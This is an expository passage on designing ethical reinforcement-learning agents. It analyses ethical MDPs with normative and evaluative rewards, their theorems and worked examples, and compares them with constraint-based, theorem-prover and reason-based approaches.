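Unlike the 2020 rule, the 2022 consistency rule allows a negative rating for an action that a norm expressly permits. An expressly permitted action can therefore be bad, like one of Chisholm's offences, but it receives the same rewards as a neutral action.

Suppose the designer rates letting the garden gate slam at −0.3 without prohibiting it. Closing the gate quietly takes the robot one extra step. With the same task rewards and discount factor as before, and no flowerpot to set upright, the two policies have these values:

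| Policy | V_0 | V_N | V_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the gate slam and keep to the path | 6.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Close the gate quietly and keep to the path | 4.58 | 0 | 0 |

Both policies are ethical, and the one that slams the gate is ethical-optimal. Raising the ethical weight makes no difference, because both moral values are zero.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues explain that they set the reward for such acts to zero so as not to restrict the agent's choices further. Even a small negative reward would in effect prohibit the act rather than just discourage it, because their method raises the ethical weight until every optimal policy has the highest possible moral value. If the robot lost 0.3 for slamming the gate at its first step, closing it quietly would score higher once the weight exceeded 1.62/0.3 = 5.4. The method would choose a weight above that, so the robot would always close the gate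 quietly.

Setting the reward to zero is therefore the simplest way to keep a bad act optional under this method, but it also leaves the negative half of the scale with no effect on behaviour. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues note that, in practice, the designer needs to rate only the praiseworthy actions. A designer who wants to discourage slamming the gate has to prohibit it, with the same penalty as trampling the flowers.

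### The soundness theorem

The 2022 paper again uses the stricter 2020 definition, under which a policy is ethical only if V_N is 0 and V_E is as high as any policy can make it.

The soundness theorem concerns the moral rewards alone, before the designer adds the agent's own task. If the existence condition holds, every policy that is optimal for R_v is ethical. The proof is short:

1. Let M be the highest evaluative value that any policy can reach. No policy can have V_N above 0 or V_E above M, so the sum V_N + V_E can never exceed M.
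2. By the existence condition, some policy has V_N = 0 and V_E = M. The highest possible sum is therefore exactly M, and every policy that is optimal for R_v reaches it.
3. If such a policy had a V_N of −0.5, its V_E would have to be M + 0.5, which is impossible. The same argument works for any other shortfall, so the policy has V_N = 0 and V_E = M.

The theorem needs this condition, as an example shows. Suppose a norm obliges the robot to hand medicine to a neighbour, an action rated 0, at the same moment that it has its only chance to catch a falling flowerpot, an action rated 1. Handing over the medicine gives R_v = 0 and catching the pot gives R_v = −1 + 1 = 0, so an agent that maximises R_v has no reason to prefer its duty. The theorem does not apply here because no policy has both V_N = 0 and the highest V_E.

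The theorem also assumes that the most praiseworthy behaviour is the one with the highest discounted sum. With the civility game's discount factor of 0.7, one deed rated 1 at the first step has a value of 1, while two such deeds at the fourth and fifth steps have a combined value of only 0.58. A policy with the one early deed would therefore count as more praiseworthy than a policy with the two later ones.

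The method then adds R_0 to bring back the agent's task and, as in 2021, looks for a large enough ethical weight. The search is now simpler because, among the policies that are best at some weight, the algorithm compares only the two with the highest moral values. As the weight rises, each new best policy has a higher moral value than the one before, so the policy with the second-highest moral value is always the last to be best before the ethical policy.

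### The civility game at the new scale

The 2022 example uses the version of the game in which the right walker stands still at its first step half the time. The three policies now have these values:

| Policy | V_0 | V_N | V_E | Best when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 to 5.2 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0 | 0.24 | 7 or more |

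The unethical walker has a V_N of −0.5 because the garbage it throws hits the other walker in only half the runs. The other two policies have the same values as in the 2021 workshop paper, except that their moral values are one tenth as large.

The switches come from setting the combined scores equal:

- Unethical and regimented: 4.67 − 0.5w = 1.43 + 0.12w, so w is about 5.2
- Regimented and ethical: 1.43 + 0.12w = 0.59 + 0.24w, so w = 7

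In 2021, a weight just above 0.7 was enough because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had set the moral rewards at 10 and −10. The 2022 formulas give rewards of 1 and −1, a tenth of the size, so the weight has to be ten times as large. A weight of 0.71 on a reward of 10 and a weight of 7.1 on a reward of 1 both give the walker 7.1 for using the wastebasket.

The first switch rose from 0.24 to 5.2 because the right walker's random start also raises it, as in the workshop paper.

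The paper's learning experiment still uses the older rewards of 10 and −10. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues derive a weight of 7.1 for the new rewards of 1 and −1, but report training the walker with a weight of 0.71 and reaching a moral value of 2.4, both of which match the older rewards. The mismatch doesn't affect the theorem, but it could mislead anyone who tries to repeat the experiment. With the new rewards and a weight of 0.71, the unethical policy scores about 4.3 and the ethical one about 0.8, so the walker would learn to throw the garbage.

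### A second moral value: respect

The method's next test was a chatbot that surveys people while they play the video game Pong. Rodríguez Soto worked on it with Eric Roselló-Marín and others, and his thesis includes their paper, *An Ethical Conversational Agent to Respectfully Conduct In-Game Surveys* (2022). The moral value is respect, which here means not interrupting a player who is absorbed in the game. At each step the chatbot either asks a question or waits, and it receives these rewards:

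- **Individual:** 1 for each valid answer
- **Normative:** −2 for asking an absorbed player, for asking a question that gets a slow or invalid answer, or for waiting when the player is not absorbed
- **Evaluative:** 1 for asking a player who is not absorbed and getting a quick, valid answer

The algorithm found that the ethical weight had to exceed about 0.492, and the researchers set it to 0.5. They trained the chatbot on 1,000 games with a simulated player and compared it with one that received only the individual reward. The chatbot with all three rewards asked most of its questions in the menus between levels, and it got valid answers to a larger share of its questions than the other chatbot did.

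Roselló-Marín and his co-authors add that the scale of the moral rewards does not affect which policy is ethical-optimal, as long as praiseworthy acts earn positive rewards and blameworthy acts earn negative ones. This is true if the designer multiplies all the moral rewards by the same number, but it may not be if only some of them change. For example, when an agent has time for only one of two good deeds, the relative size of their rewards can decide which one it must do to be ethical.

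The chatbot's rewards also differ from the 2022 formulas. The penalty is 2 instead of 1, and it can depend on the player's answer, which the chatbot does not control. The simulated player never gives a valid answer in the starting menu, so asking a question there incurs the penalty. Waiting there does too, because the player is not yet absorbed in the game. So no policy can reach V_N = 0, and none is ethical under the 2022 definition.

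## Which policies the definition counts as ethical

The definition judges a policy by V_N and V_E separately, but the agent learns from a weighted sum that includes both. Dividing the reward in two can therefore change which policies count as ethical only where the definition and the training select different policies.

### When one moral reward is enough

If the existence condition holds, the ethical policies are exactly those with the highest sum V_N + V_E, so a single moral reward would work just as well.

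Later restatements of the model merge the normative and evaluative rewards. In his thesis, Rodríguez Soto defines an ethical policy as one that maximises the accumulated moral reward, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* lists R_N + R_E as one component.

Adding the normative and evaluative rewards together loses very little information, even at a single step. Under the 2022 rules, a prohibited action has a negative rating, so it never earns an evaluative reward, and the sign of the sum shows which kind of reward the agent received. The exception is when the agent does a good deed instead of a duty, as when the robot caught a falling flowerpot instead of handing over the medicine and received a total reward of 0.

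### When no policy is best on both counts

The existence condition can fail in ordinary situations. The example below is invented, and its results are calculated from the definitions, not taken from the papers.

A delivery robot has three routes to a door. It sets upright every fallen flowerpot it passes, so its only decision is which route to take. It receives an evaluative reward of 1 for each pot and a penalty of 1 for stepping on the flower bed. Rewards and penalties are not discounted.

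- Route A crosses the flower bed once and passes four fallen pots.
- Route B keeps to a long path and passes two.
- Route C keeps to a short path and passes none.

| Policy | V_0 | V_N | V_E | Score with both moral weights at w | Score with the normative weight at 3w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −1 | 4 | 5 + 3w | 5 + w |
| B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 + 2w | 3 + 2w |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

None of the three policies is ethical. B and C share the highest normative value, 0, but only A has the highest evaluative value, 4.

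With equal moral weights, C scores highest until w reaches 1/3, and A scores highest above that. B never scores highest, because A's score is always 2 + w higher. Raising the ethical weight above 1/3 therefore makes the robot cross the flower bed, even though a larger ethical weight is the usual remedy for an agent that neglects ethics.

The 2021 algorithm would not detect this problem, because it never checks whether the policy it chooses also has the highest V_N. It collects the policies that score highest at some ethical weight, which here are C and A. It then picks the one with the highest V_N + V_E, which is A, and returns a weight just above 1/3. Under the wording in Rodríguez Soto's thesis, A would count as ethical, since its V_N + V_E of 3 is the highest of the three policies.

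Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues said in 2021 that they kept the rewards separate to avoid an agent that accumulates praiseworthy acts while disregarding some of its duties. The definition does count such an agent's policy as unethical, since no number of flowerpots would make route A ethical. But separate rewards do not always stop the robot from learning that policy. With equal weights, the robot learns from the same sum that a single moral reward would give it, and it takes route A. If the existence condition holds, however, no optimal policy makes up for broken norms with praise, so there is no such behavior for separate rewards to prevent.

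Separate rewards could make a difference in training if they had different weights. Suppose the normative weight is three times the evaluative weight w. C is then best below w = 1, A between 1 and 2, and B above 2. The robot still tramples the flowers in the middle range, but a large enough weight now leads to B. If the normative weight is more than 3⅓ times the evaluative one, the middle range disappears, and the robot switches directly from C to B at w = 1.5. If it is no more than twice as large, B is never best. These limits are specific to the example, where A earns 2 more than B in praise for a penalty of 1. The ratio of the two weights doesn't matter when the existence condition holds, but here it determines whether the robot keeps off the flowers.

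The designer can also check whether the condition holds, which requires having the two rewards separately and not only the merged one. The check involves solving three ordinary MDPs, one for the highest V_N, one for the highest V_E and one for the highest V_N + V_E. An ethical policy exists exactly when, from every state, the highest V_N + V_E equals the highest V_N plus the highest V_E. In the example the highest sum is 3, but the separate maxima add up to 4, so there is no ethical policy.

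### Putting norms first

With a lexicographic order, the designer doesn't need to find the right ratio. Suppose the designer ranks policies by V_N, breaks ties by V_E, and any remaining ties by V_0. B and C tie on norms, and B wins because it scores higher on praise. Route A is eliminated at the first step, regardless of how many flowerpots lie along it.

Whenever ethical-optimal policies exist under the 2021 definition, this rule selects exactly those policies. A policy that is best on both moral values is among the policies with the highest V_N, and it has the highest V_E of that group. When no policy is ethical, the rule still selects at least one, because some policy in that group always has the highest V_E. The rule also matches what Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues said they wanted from separate rewards more closely than their equal weights do.

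The order of the lower objectives is a separate choice. If the task comes second and praise last, C is best because it is the fastest option that follows the norms. Putting praise first would lead the robot onto the flower bed again.

Singh and colleagues tested a softer version of norms-first scoring in Craftax, the survival game in which agents may not kill harmless creatures. Each complete game receives its own score, calculated from the agent's game points and its number of kills v:

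score = g(v) × points − c × v

In the strictest version, c is 10, and g is almost 1 for a game without kills and almost 0 after the first kill. A 35-point game without kills scores about 34.9, while the same game with one kill scores about −9.9. Another version allows one kill per game and lowers c to 1.

The agent with a budget of one kill exceeded it in 0.4% of roughly 2,400 games. An agent trained on a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.1 on the penalty, killed more than once in 13.8%. Singh and colleagues compared these two agents because their average game points were close, at 34.2 and 35.3. But the weighted agent also killed nearly twice as often per step, so part of the difference may come from its laxer setting. They tested more convincingly whether the difference came from the budgeted agent seeing its running totals of points and penalties, which it needs in order to know how much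 of its budget is left. A weighted agent that received the same totals still behaved like the other weighted agents.

The two approaches performed similarly for agents meant never to kill. The strict norms-first agent averaged 30.9 points and almost never killed, while the agent with the full penalty averaged 31.8 points and killed in 1% of games.

Even the strict version does not give norms absolute priority, because training maximises the average score over many games. One kill in every hundred games lowers that average by only about 0.45. A policy with that record would therefore score higher than one that never kills if it gained an extra half point in every game, whereas a true lexicographic order would rank it lower.

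### When praise becomes compulsory

In their 2021 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, for simplicity, call every policy that misses either maximum "unethical". Route C would therefore be unethical, even though it breaks no norm and delivers the parcel fastest. In the civility game, the term covers both the regimented walker and the one who throws garbage at someone. In the 2022 version of the game, the regimented walker is still not ethical, although it earns half of the available praise.

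This result is odd for a model with these philosophical sources. The 2022 paper introduces the evaluative dimension to account for acts that are good but not obligatory, yet it later requires an ethical agent to act "in the most praiseworthy way". The definition therefore fits one answer to the paradox of supererogation, which is that the best act is never optional.

The evaluative requirement can also be harder to meet than the norms. A robot subject only to prohibitions can satisfy all of them by standing still. To meet the evaluative requirement, it must follow a policy that earns at least as much praise as any other, so a robot that rights nine flowerpots out of ten fails if another policy would have righted them all. The norms set the minimum that Urmson had in mind, but the definition also requires the agent to earn the maximum for praiseworthy acts.

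In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede that the definition may seem too restrictive and ask readers to take it as a requirement for the theoretical guarantees. They compare it with game theory's assumption that rational agents always maximise their utility, from which the field derives its main results.

The comparison with game theory only partly supports the definition. Game theorists assume maximisation to predict what players will do, and the embedding theorem likewise assumes a learner that maximises its reward. It doesn't follow that a policy just below the maximum deserves the label "unethical". The strict standard is necessary only to guarantee that the agent performs good deeds as well as complying with the norms. If the designer doesn't need that guarantee and sets R_E to zero everywhere, the ethical policies are those with the highest V_N. A finite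 MDP always has such a policy, so the existence condition holds, and the same theorem guarantees that a large enough weight produces the regimented walker. In the 2021 version of the game, any weight above 0.24 would be enough.

Rodríguez Soto gives a different answer in his thesis, where he asks why a policy that obtains 95% of the possible moral reward should not be called ethical. He replies that if some good acts are optional, the designer should leave them out of the moral value. He adds that a more relaxed definition would be interesting future work.

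This reply keeps the definition consistent, but the evaluative reward loses its original purpose. If designers leave out optional good deeds, R_E can reward only deeds that the agent has to do, which makes it a second way to specify duties. The agent also has no reason to perform the optional deeds, so a designer who would like the robot to set fallen flowerpots upright, without insisting on it, can only make this compulsory or leave it out.

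### A threshold or three grades

One relaxed definition would require a minimum amount of praise instead of the maximum. A policy would be ethical if V_N = 0 and V_E is at least some threshold b, and the ethical-optimal policy would be the ethical policy with the highest individual value. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly suggests selecting policies that meet minimum thresholds on several "virtue" dimensions.

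In the flowerpot example, a threshold of 2 makes B ethical and a threshold of 0 adds C. A threshold of 3 leaves no ethical policy, because only A has that much praise. With a threshold of 1, the robot could take route B on half of its trips and route C on the other half. It would right one pot per trip on average, which is exactly enough, and its individual value would be 4.5 instead of B's 3. When the threshold applies to an average, the best ethical policy may therefore be one that chooses at random.

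In the 2022 civility game, the regimented policy would count as ethical if the threshold were half the available praise, and a weight between 5.2 and 7 would produce that policy. With Rodríguez Soto's threshold of 95%, the best choice is to follow the ethical policy in nine runs out of ten and the regimented policy in the other. The garbage would then reach the wastebasket in 95% of runs, and the individual value would rise from 0.59 to about 0.67.

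No ethical weight makes that mixture the only optimal policy. At a weight of 7, the ethical policy, the regimented policy and every mixture of the two are tied. Above 7 only the ethical policy is optimal, and just below 7 only the regimented one is. The paper's reply therefore has some merit, since a weighted sum can reliably lead an agent to the most praiseworthy policy but cannot reliably make it stop at 95%. A designer who wants a threshold needs another method, such as a constraint on V_E.

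A threshold also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because it still requires a minimum amount of praise. This requirement resembles the duty to give something to charity, which doesn't specify when or to whom. Some duties may work this way, but the acts that interested Urmson would still become compulsory whenever the agent needed them to reach the minimum.

The other option is to stop sorting policies into only two classes. The existing values are enough to define three grades:

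- **Wrong:** V_N is below 0, so the policy sometimes breaks a norm.
- **Permissible:** V_N = 0.
- **Fully praiseworthy:** V_N = 0, and no other policy with V_N = 0 has a higher V_E.

A fully praiseworthy policy is also permissible, just as a supererogatory act is. Route A is wrong, C is permissible, and B is fully praiseworthy, although A earns more praise than B. The policies in the civility game fall into the same three classes, and the regimented walker's policy is permissible but not fully praiseworthy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues came close to this classification in 2020, when they compared a society that enforces only the norm with the intermediate stages in the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development.

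Two moral rewards can separate permissible policies from the best ones, which a single reward cannot do. Knoks and Slavkovik consider what moral terms could mean for an agent with a single moral reward. They conclude that the reward itself cannot express right and wrong, since rewards come in degrees and rightness does not. An action can still be right if it belongs to the policy that maximises the moral reward, but that policy is also the morally best one, so nothing good is optional. With two rewards, V_N can be used to test whether a policy is permissible (V_N = 0), and V_E to rank the permissible policies. Used this way, the two rewards give a different answer from a single merged reward. The definition of an ethical policy loses this advantage because it requires a policy to maximise both V_N and V_E.

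Since grades do not determine which policy to train, the designer could choose the permissible policy with the highest V_0 + wV_E. The robot then takes route C if w is below 1.5 and route B if it is above. The weight now represents how much of its own task the robot should give up for a unit of praise. No value of w will make the robot step on the flowers, since route A is no longer available. This is close to Horgan and Timmons's idea of reasons that confer merit on an act without requiring it. The agent is no longer guaranteed to do the good deed, but that is part of what it means for the deed to be optional.

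### Never, or as rarely as possible

All three grades depend on the test V_N = 0. A policy that lapses in even one run in a million fails this test, because the lapse puts V_N slightly below 0.

The 2021 definition requires only the highest achievable V_N, which is a much weaker requirement when the agent cannot obey every norm. Suppose both paths to the door are icy, and the robot slides onto the flower bed 10% of the time on one and 5% on the other. With a penalty of 4 and no discounting, the normative values are −0.4 and −0.2. The second path meets the 2021 normative requirement, even though the robot damages the flowers in 5% of runs.

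That seems fair to a robot with no better option, but very different behavior can have the same average. Suppose a third path causes a small breach on every trip, with a penalty of 0.2. Its V_N is the same as that of the path where the robot slides onto the flowers in one run out of twenty, so both meet the requirement. If they are also equal in praise, the robot chooses the faster one. Singh and colleagues' objection to judging conduct by averages applies to this wording but not to V_N = 0.

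Discounting also makes V_N depend, oddly, on when the robot crosses the bed. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 4 lowers V_N by 3.6 at the second step but by only about 1.55 at the tenth. If the robot has to cross eventually, it therefore maximizes V_N by putting off the offence for as long as it can.

The strict version has the opposite problem, because it can count no policy as ethical. In the icy paths example, no policy achieves V_N = 0. The 2020 definition also requires V_N = 0 from every state, including states the agent would never enter. Suppose the model includes a state where the robot is in the middle of the flower bed and any move would crush more flowers. Then no policy meets the requirement, even one that always keeps the robot on the path. A sensible fix would be to require V_N = 0 only from states that the policy can reach from the start.

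Obligations make the strict version even harder to satisfy. When a state has two obligations, the agent can fulfil at most one, so it loses at least 1 under the 2022 formula. With five obligations, it loses at least 4. If every route passes through such a state, V_N = 0 is impossible.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set true dilemmas aside, but two duties can apply at the same time without creating a true dilemma. Knoks and Slavkovik use a standard example in which you can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. Almost everyone agrees that you should save the child. Knoks and Slavkovik add that the promise still matters, which helps explain why you feel you should apologise afterwards.

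If the designer makes both actions obligatory, saving the child incurs a penalty of 1 for the broken promise and going to dinner incurs a penalty of 1 for the neglected child, so the two are equal on norms. If the designer also rates the rescue at 1 and the dinner at 0, the rescue has the highest V_N (−1) and the highest V_E, so it is ethical under the 2021 definition. The remaining penalty can naturally be read as the part of the promise that calls for an apology. Under the 2022 definition, the same penalty means that no one in that position is ethical, including the rescuer.

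### Earning the same praise twice

The highest V_E causes trouble of its own, because the evaluative reward pays for every praiseworthy act, including acts that are needed only because of something the agent did. Consider again the robot that finds a fallen flowerpot one step along its path and earns 2 for righting it, with γ = 0.9. Suppose it can also knock the pot over, and the designer has not prohibited this. These figures are again calculations from the definitions:

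| Policy | V_0 | V_N | V_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right the pot once and deliver the parcel | 4.58 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Right the pot, knock it over, right it again, and so on forever | −10 | 0 | 9.47 |

The second robot has the highest V_E, so the definition counts it as ethical and the first as not ethical. Starting from the gate, the sensible policy has the highest combined score at ethical weights between 0.9 and 1.9. The embedding method requires the designer to set the weight above 1.9, where the robot stops delivering parcels and repeatedly knocks over the same flowerpot and picks it up.

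The obvious fix is to add a norm against knocking over flowerpots. With a penalty of 4, each round of the game loses the robot more reward than it earns, so an agent trained on the summed reward will right the pot once and go on to the door, as most people would want. But the highest V_E that any policy can reach is still 9.47, and reaching it now requires breaking a norm. The existence condition therefore fails, and no policy is ethical under the two-part definition. The norms-first order avoids this problem because it maximizes V_E only among policies that never knock the pot over.

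Part of the problem is that the published formula replaces negative ratings with zero. Suppose the designer rates knocking over the pot at −2 without prohibiting it. The robot then receives 0 for knocking the pot over and 2 for righting it, so it gains from each round. If it received the −2 instead, it would gain nothing by repeating the cycle, because the reward of 2 comes one step later and is discounted to slightly less than the loss.

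A designer could also reward the agent only for pots that someone else knocked over, but the state would then have to record who knocked over each pot. Singh and colleagues avoid the issue in Craftax by using only penalties, so that ethics is not "a competing reward stream to game".

A milder effect remains even when the agent cannot create the need for help. Suppose two streets lead to the same door, and on one of them someone has dropped their shopping, which takes one extra step to help with. If helping earns a reward of 1, an ethical robot has to take that street, because it would earn less praise on the other. If the designer instead makes helping obligatory, with a penalty of 1 for walking past, the robot can achieve V_N = 0 on either street. The ethical-optimal policy then avoids the person by taking the empty street, which saves a step.

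## Norms as penalties or as constraints, 2021 to 2026

An ethical MDP penalizes norm violations and relies on the ethical weight to make the penalty large enough to prevent them. A designer can instead exclude every policy that violates the norms and let the agent choose the best remaining policy for its task. The strict requirement V_N = 0 already excludes those policies by definition, but the agent in an ethical MDP still learns from the sum of its task reward and the weighted ethical reward.

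Most researchers have tried to produce ethical behaviour by changing the reward function. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a review of work published before January 2024, lists 22 papers that do this and only three that use constrained or safe reinforcement learning, which restricts what the agent may do. The 22 include papers on the ethical MDP, which also rewards good acts, so fewer than 22 use penalties alone.

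Vishwanath and colleagues also found that research teams rarely share test environments and generally compare an ethical agent with one that has no ethics. Few studies therefore compare penalties directly with constraints, and those that do are small.

### Ruling policies out

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), had two objections to putting ethics in the reward. Small changes to a reward can have large and unpredictable effects on behaviour, and adding a moral reward to a task reward converts between things that may have no common measure. In their design, a moral principle ρ sorts all policies into moral and immoral ones, and the system solves this problem:

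maximise V_0(π) subject to ρ(π)

They offer three versions of ρ, each a deliberate simplification of an ethical theory:

- **Divine command theory:** the designer lists forbidden states, and the policy must have no chance of entering one.
- **Prima facie duties:** neglecting a duty carries a penalty, and the expected total penalty must not exceed a tolerance.
- **Virtue ethics:** the designer supplies records of exemplary behaviour, and in each state the policy must take an action that some exemplar took there.

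If the delivery robot is forbidden to cross the flower bed, it can only take the path, which is worth 6.2. Under prima facie duties, if each crossing carries an undiscounted penalty of 4 and the tolerance is 0.4, the robot may cross the bed in one run out of ten. Its best policy is to cross that often, which gives a value of 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 6.38.

This limit does not depend on the scale of the task reward. If the reward for delivery rose from 10 to 100, the robot would still cross in only one run out of ten. With a fixed ethical weight of 1 instead of the limit, the same increase would make it start crossing every time.

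None of the three versions rewards praiseworthy acts. The virtue version comes closest to covering them. The robot must stop to right a fallen flowerpot if every exemplar did, but if any of them walked past, righting the pot is optional and the robot will walk past because that is faster.

Svegliato and colleagues find the best moral policy with a linear program. Its variables are the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. A policy's value is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. To forbid a state, the designer sets the number to zero for every action that might lead there. A tolerance adds one more linear inequality. Unlike Q-learning, this method needs the transition probabilities in advance. But the designer can use it to detect when no policy satisfies the principle, whereas maximizing a weighted sum always yields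 an optimal policy, even if every available policy breaks a norm.

Svegliato and colleagues define the "price of morality" as the largest loss in task value, across all states, relative to the best policy that ignores ethics. They measured it for a simulated car on three trips across a city. The car could drive at the speed limit or 10 miles per hour above or below it, and it met heavy pedestrian traffic 20% of the time.

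| Principle | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command: never speed | 14.6% | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| Divine command: never speed, and slow down for heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Prima facie duties, tolerance 3 | 16.1% | 16.5% | 24.3% |
| Prima facie duties, tolerance 9 | 7.9% | 7.2% | 18.9% |
| Virtue: drive like cautious drivers | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Virtue: also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.9% | 94.4% | 30.3% |

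The second and fifth rows are identical, even though their principles are named after rival theories. The cautious drivers kept to the speed limit in light pedestrian traffic and drove below it in heavy traffic, which is also the fastest driving that the stricter list of forbidden states allows.

The last row does not fit the formal definition. Adding exemplars can only add permitted actions, so it should never raise the cost. The experiment seems to have required the car to match both kinds of exemplar at once.

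Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program the car twice, once by editing the rewards and once by setting duties, penalties and a tolerance. The car was allowed to speed in light pedestrian traffic, or drive at the limit in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average. It was never allowed to speed in heavy traffic. Every policy made with duties was optimal and averaged exactly one violation, while most of those made by editing rewards either broke the requirements or were slower than necessary. The experts took 45 minutes on average to edit the rewards and 24 minutes to set the duties.

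The task suited the constraint because "at most once on average" can be written directly as a tolerance. With a weighted sum, policies with different numbers of violations tie at the critical weight, which is the same difficulty as with the 95% threshold for praise. The experts also had to guess their rewards, whereas the ethical MDP has an algorithm for calculating the weight. The study is therefore better evidence against tuning rewards by hand than against moral rewards in general.

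### A theorem prover as judge

With either approach, someone has to determine which actions break a norm, and this can be complicated. Emery Neufeld gives the example of a car that must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. To apply the exception, a program needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding, and perhaps one that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

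In 2021, Neufeld and three colleagues built a "normative supervisor" to determine which actions the norms forbid. It translates the norms and facts about the current state into a deontic logic, passes them to a theorem prover, and blocks any action that the prover shows to be forbidden. If every action is forbidden, it allows only those that break the norms least.

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld used the same prover to train the agent instead of blocking its actions. The agent receives −1 whenever the prover derives that its action is forbidden, and 0 otherwise. This is a normative reward with no evaluative counterpart. The norms themselves stay outside the reward function, in a form that people can read and edit.

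The logic is defeasible, which means a rule holds unless a stronger one overrides it. If a driver is rushing a dying child to hospital and the duty to hurry outranks the speed limit, the prover finds that speeding is not forbidden, so the driver incurs no penalty. Under the 2022 formula for ethical MDPs, the driver would still incur a penalty of 1.

This solution has a drawback when the agent caused the emergency. The agent receives no penalty for breaking the overridden norm, so it has no reason to avoid getting into such conflicts. Neufeld also points to duties that apply only after the agent has broken another duty. For example, you ought to keep an appointment, but if you don't, you ought to phone. The prover forbids everything except keeping the appointment, so phoning and watching television carry the same penalty.

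Neufeld tested the method on a version of Vegan Pac-Man with three norms: Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a ghost counts as eating a person. The maze was a 5-by-3 grid with one ghost. The table gives the results of 1,000 test games for each agent.

| Trained on | Supervisor blocks actions | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
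| Game score only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Game score and penalties | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Game score only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Game score and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

With penalties alone, the agent still ate about one ghost every seven games. Nearly all of these violations were avoidable, since the same agent ate almost no ghosts, and won more often, when the supervisor also blocked its actions. Blocking alone prevented every violation but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had never learned what to do when its preferred move was unavailable. Neufeld compares this to driving up to a private road, learning there that you may not enter, and having to turn back.

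Each of the two rows for penalties represents two agents, one that learned from a weighted sum and one that put norms strictly first. Both learned the same policy, so their results were identical.

The agents differed in a larger maze with two ghosts, where they could only estimate values from a few features of the game. The weighted agent won 92% of its games and ate about 0.03 ghosts per game. The agent that put norms first stayed at its starting position, where it could not break any. Giving norms strict priority can therefore prevent an imperfect learner from ever completing its task.

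Writing the norms in logic made them easy to change. When Neufeld added a permission to eat the ghost in the small maze, retrained agents went back to eating ghosts, averaging 0.851 per game, without anyone having to adjust a reward.

### Obligations from ordered reasons

Lisa Dargasz gave rewards a smaller role in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Her agent still learns from rewards how to carry out a duty, but it decides which duty to follow by reasoning. It uses rules that link a fact to an obligation, such as "someone is in the water, so rescue them". The philosopher John Horty developed the underlying logic. At each step, the agent does the following:

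1. It identifies the morally relevant facts and the rules that they trigger.
2. It checks whether any available action satisfies all the resulting obligations. If none does, it follows the rule with the higher rank, or picks one at random if it has not learned a ranking.
3. If it now has an obligation to achieve something, such as a rescue, a neural network trained for that purpose takes control.
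4. If it has only prohibitions, a filter blocks the actions that would violate them, and the agent carries on with its task.

The agent starts without any rules. When it acts wrongly, a "moral judge" supplies the obligation the agent should have followed and the fact that was the reason for that obligation. The agent then adds the rule if it is new, and ranks it above the rules it had followed instead. The judge in the experiments was a program, but Dargasz wants people to take that role eventually.

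The test environment is a 7-by-7 grid in which the agent carries a package across a narrow bridge. One person crosses the same bridge, and the agent may push them into the water if the two collide. Another person walks along the far shore and falls in at a fixed spot. Anyone in the water drowns after a set time unless the agent pulls them out. The judge taught the reason-based agent that rescuing people takes priority over not pushing them.

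Dargasz compared this agent with one trained as an ethical MDP, which received 1 for delivering the package, a normative reward of −1 for pushing someone and an evaluative reward of 1 for a rescue. The required ethical weight was as high as 3.56 because of a single situation, in which the agent is one step from delivering the package and has to turn back for someone in the water. For runs from the usual starting position, 0.53 would have been enough. The agent was trained with a weight of 3.45, slightly too low for the guarantee.

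| Result in 1,000 runs | Reason-based agent | Ethical MDP agent |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The ethical MDP agent did better by these figures. The reason-based agent pushed someone in exactly the 44 runs in which its two obligations conflicted. The ethical MDP agent waited for the bridge to clear and still reached the drowning person in time.

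Dargasz objects that the ethical MDP agent achieved this by overfitting to one simulation. Neither the agents nor the judge could see how long a person would stay afloat, but the ethical MDP agent had learned from experience that there was time to wait. It had also learned where the second person would fall in, and it went there in advance. That explains the extra rescues, since the reason-based agent often ended the run by delivering its package before anyone fell. The ethical MDP agent had settled a moral conflict by relying on details of the simulation, and the same policy could be disastrous where people drown faster.

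Her more general objection is that a weighted reward can make an agent's priorities change abruptly at a point nobody chose. A rise in the risk of drowning from 10% to 11% per step hardly seems morally important, but it might reverse the agent's decision. The reason-based agent keeps the same priorities whatever the risk.

### What a defender of rewards can reply

The overfitting comes from the simulation more than from the rewards. If real rescuers don't know how long a person can stay afloat, the simulation should vary that time, and the agent will learn a policy that accounts for the uncertainty. Dargasz considers this option but believes the ethical MDP method cannot handle random outcomes. However, the 2021 definition includes transition probabilities, and the theorem covers random outcomes. The workshop version of the civility game also had a walker who waited at random.

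The thesis results also suggest what an agent trained under uncertainty would do. Dargasz placed the reason-based agent in the dilemma 1,000 times, with a 50% chance that a collision would push the other person into the water and a fixed chance of drowning at each step. The last column below is a rough estimate, not a result from the thesis. It is the number of rescues multiplied by the chance of surviving one step, assuming the bridge clears after that step.

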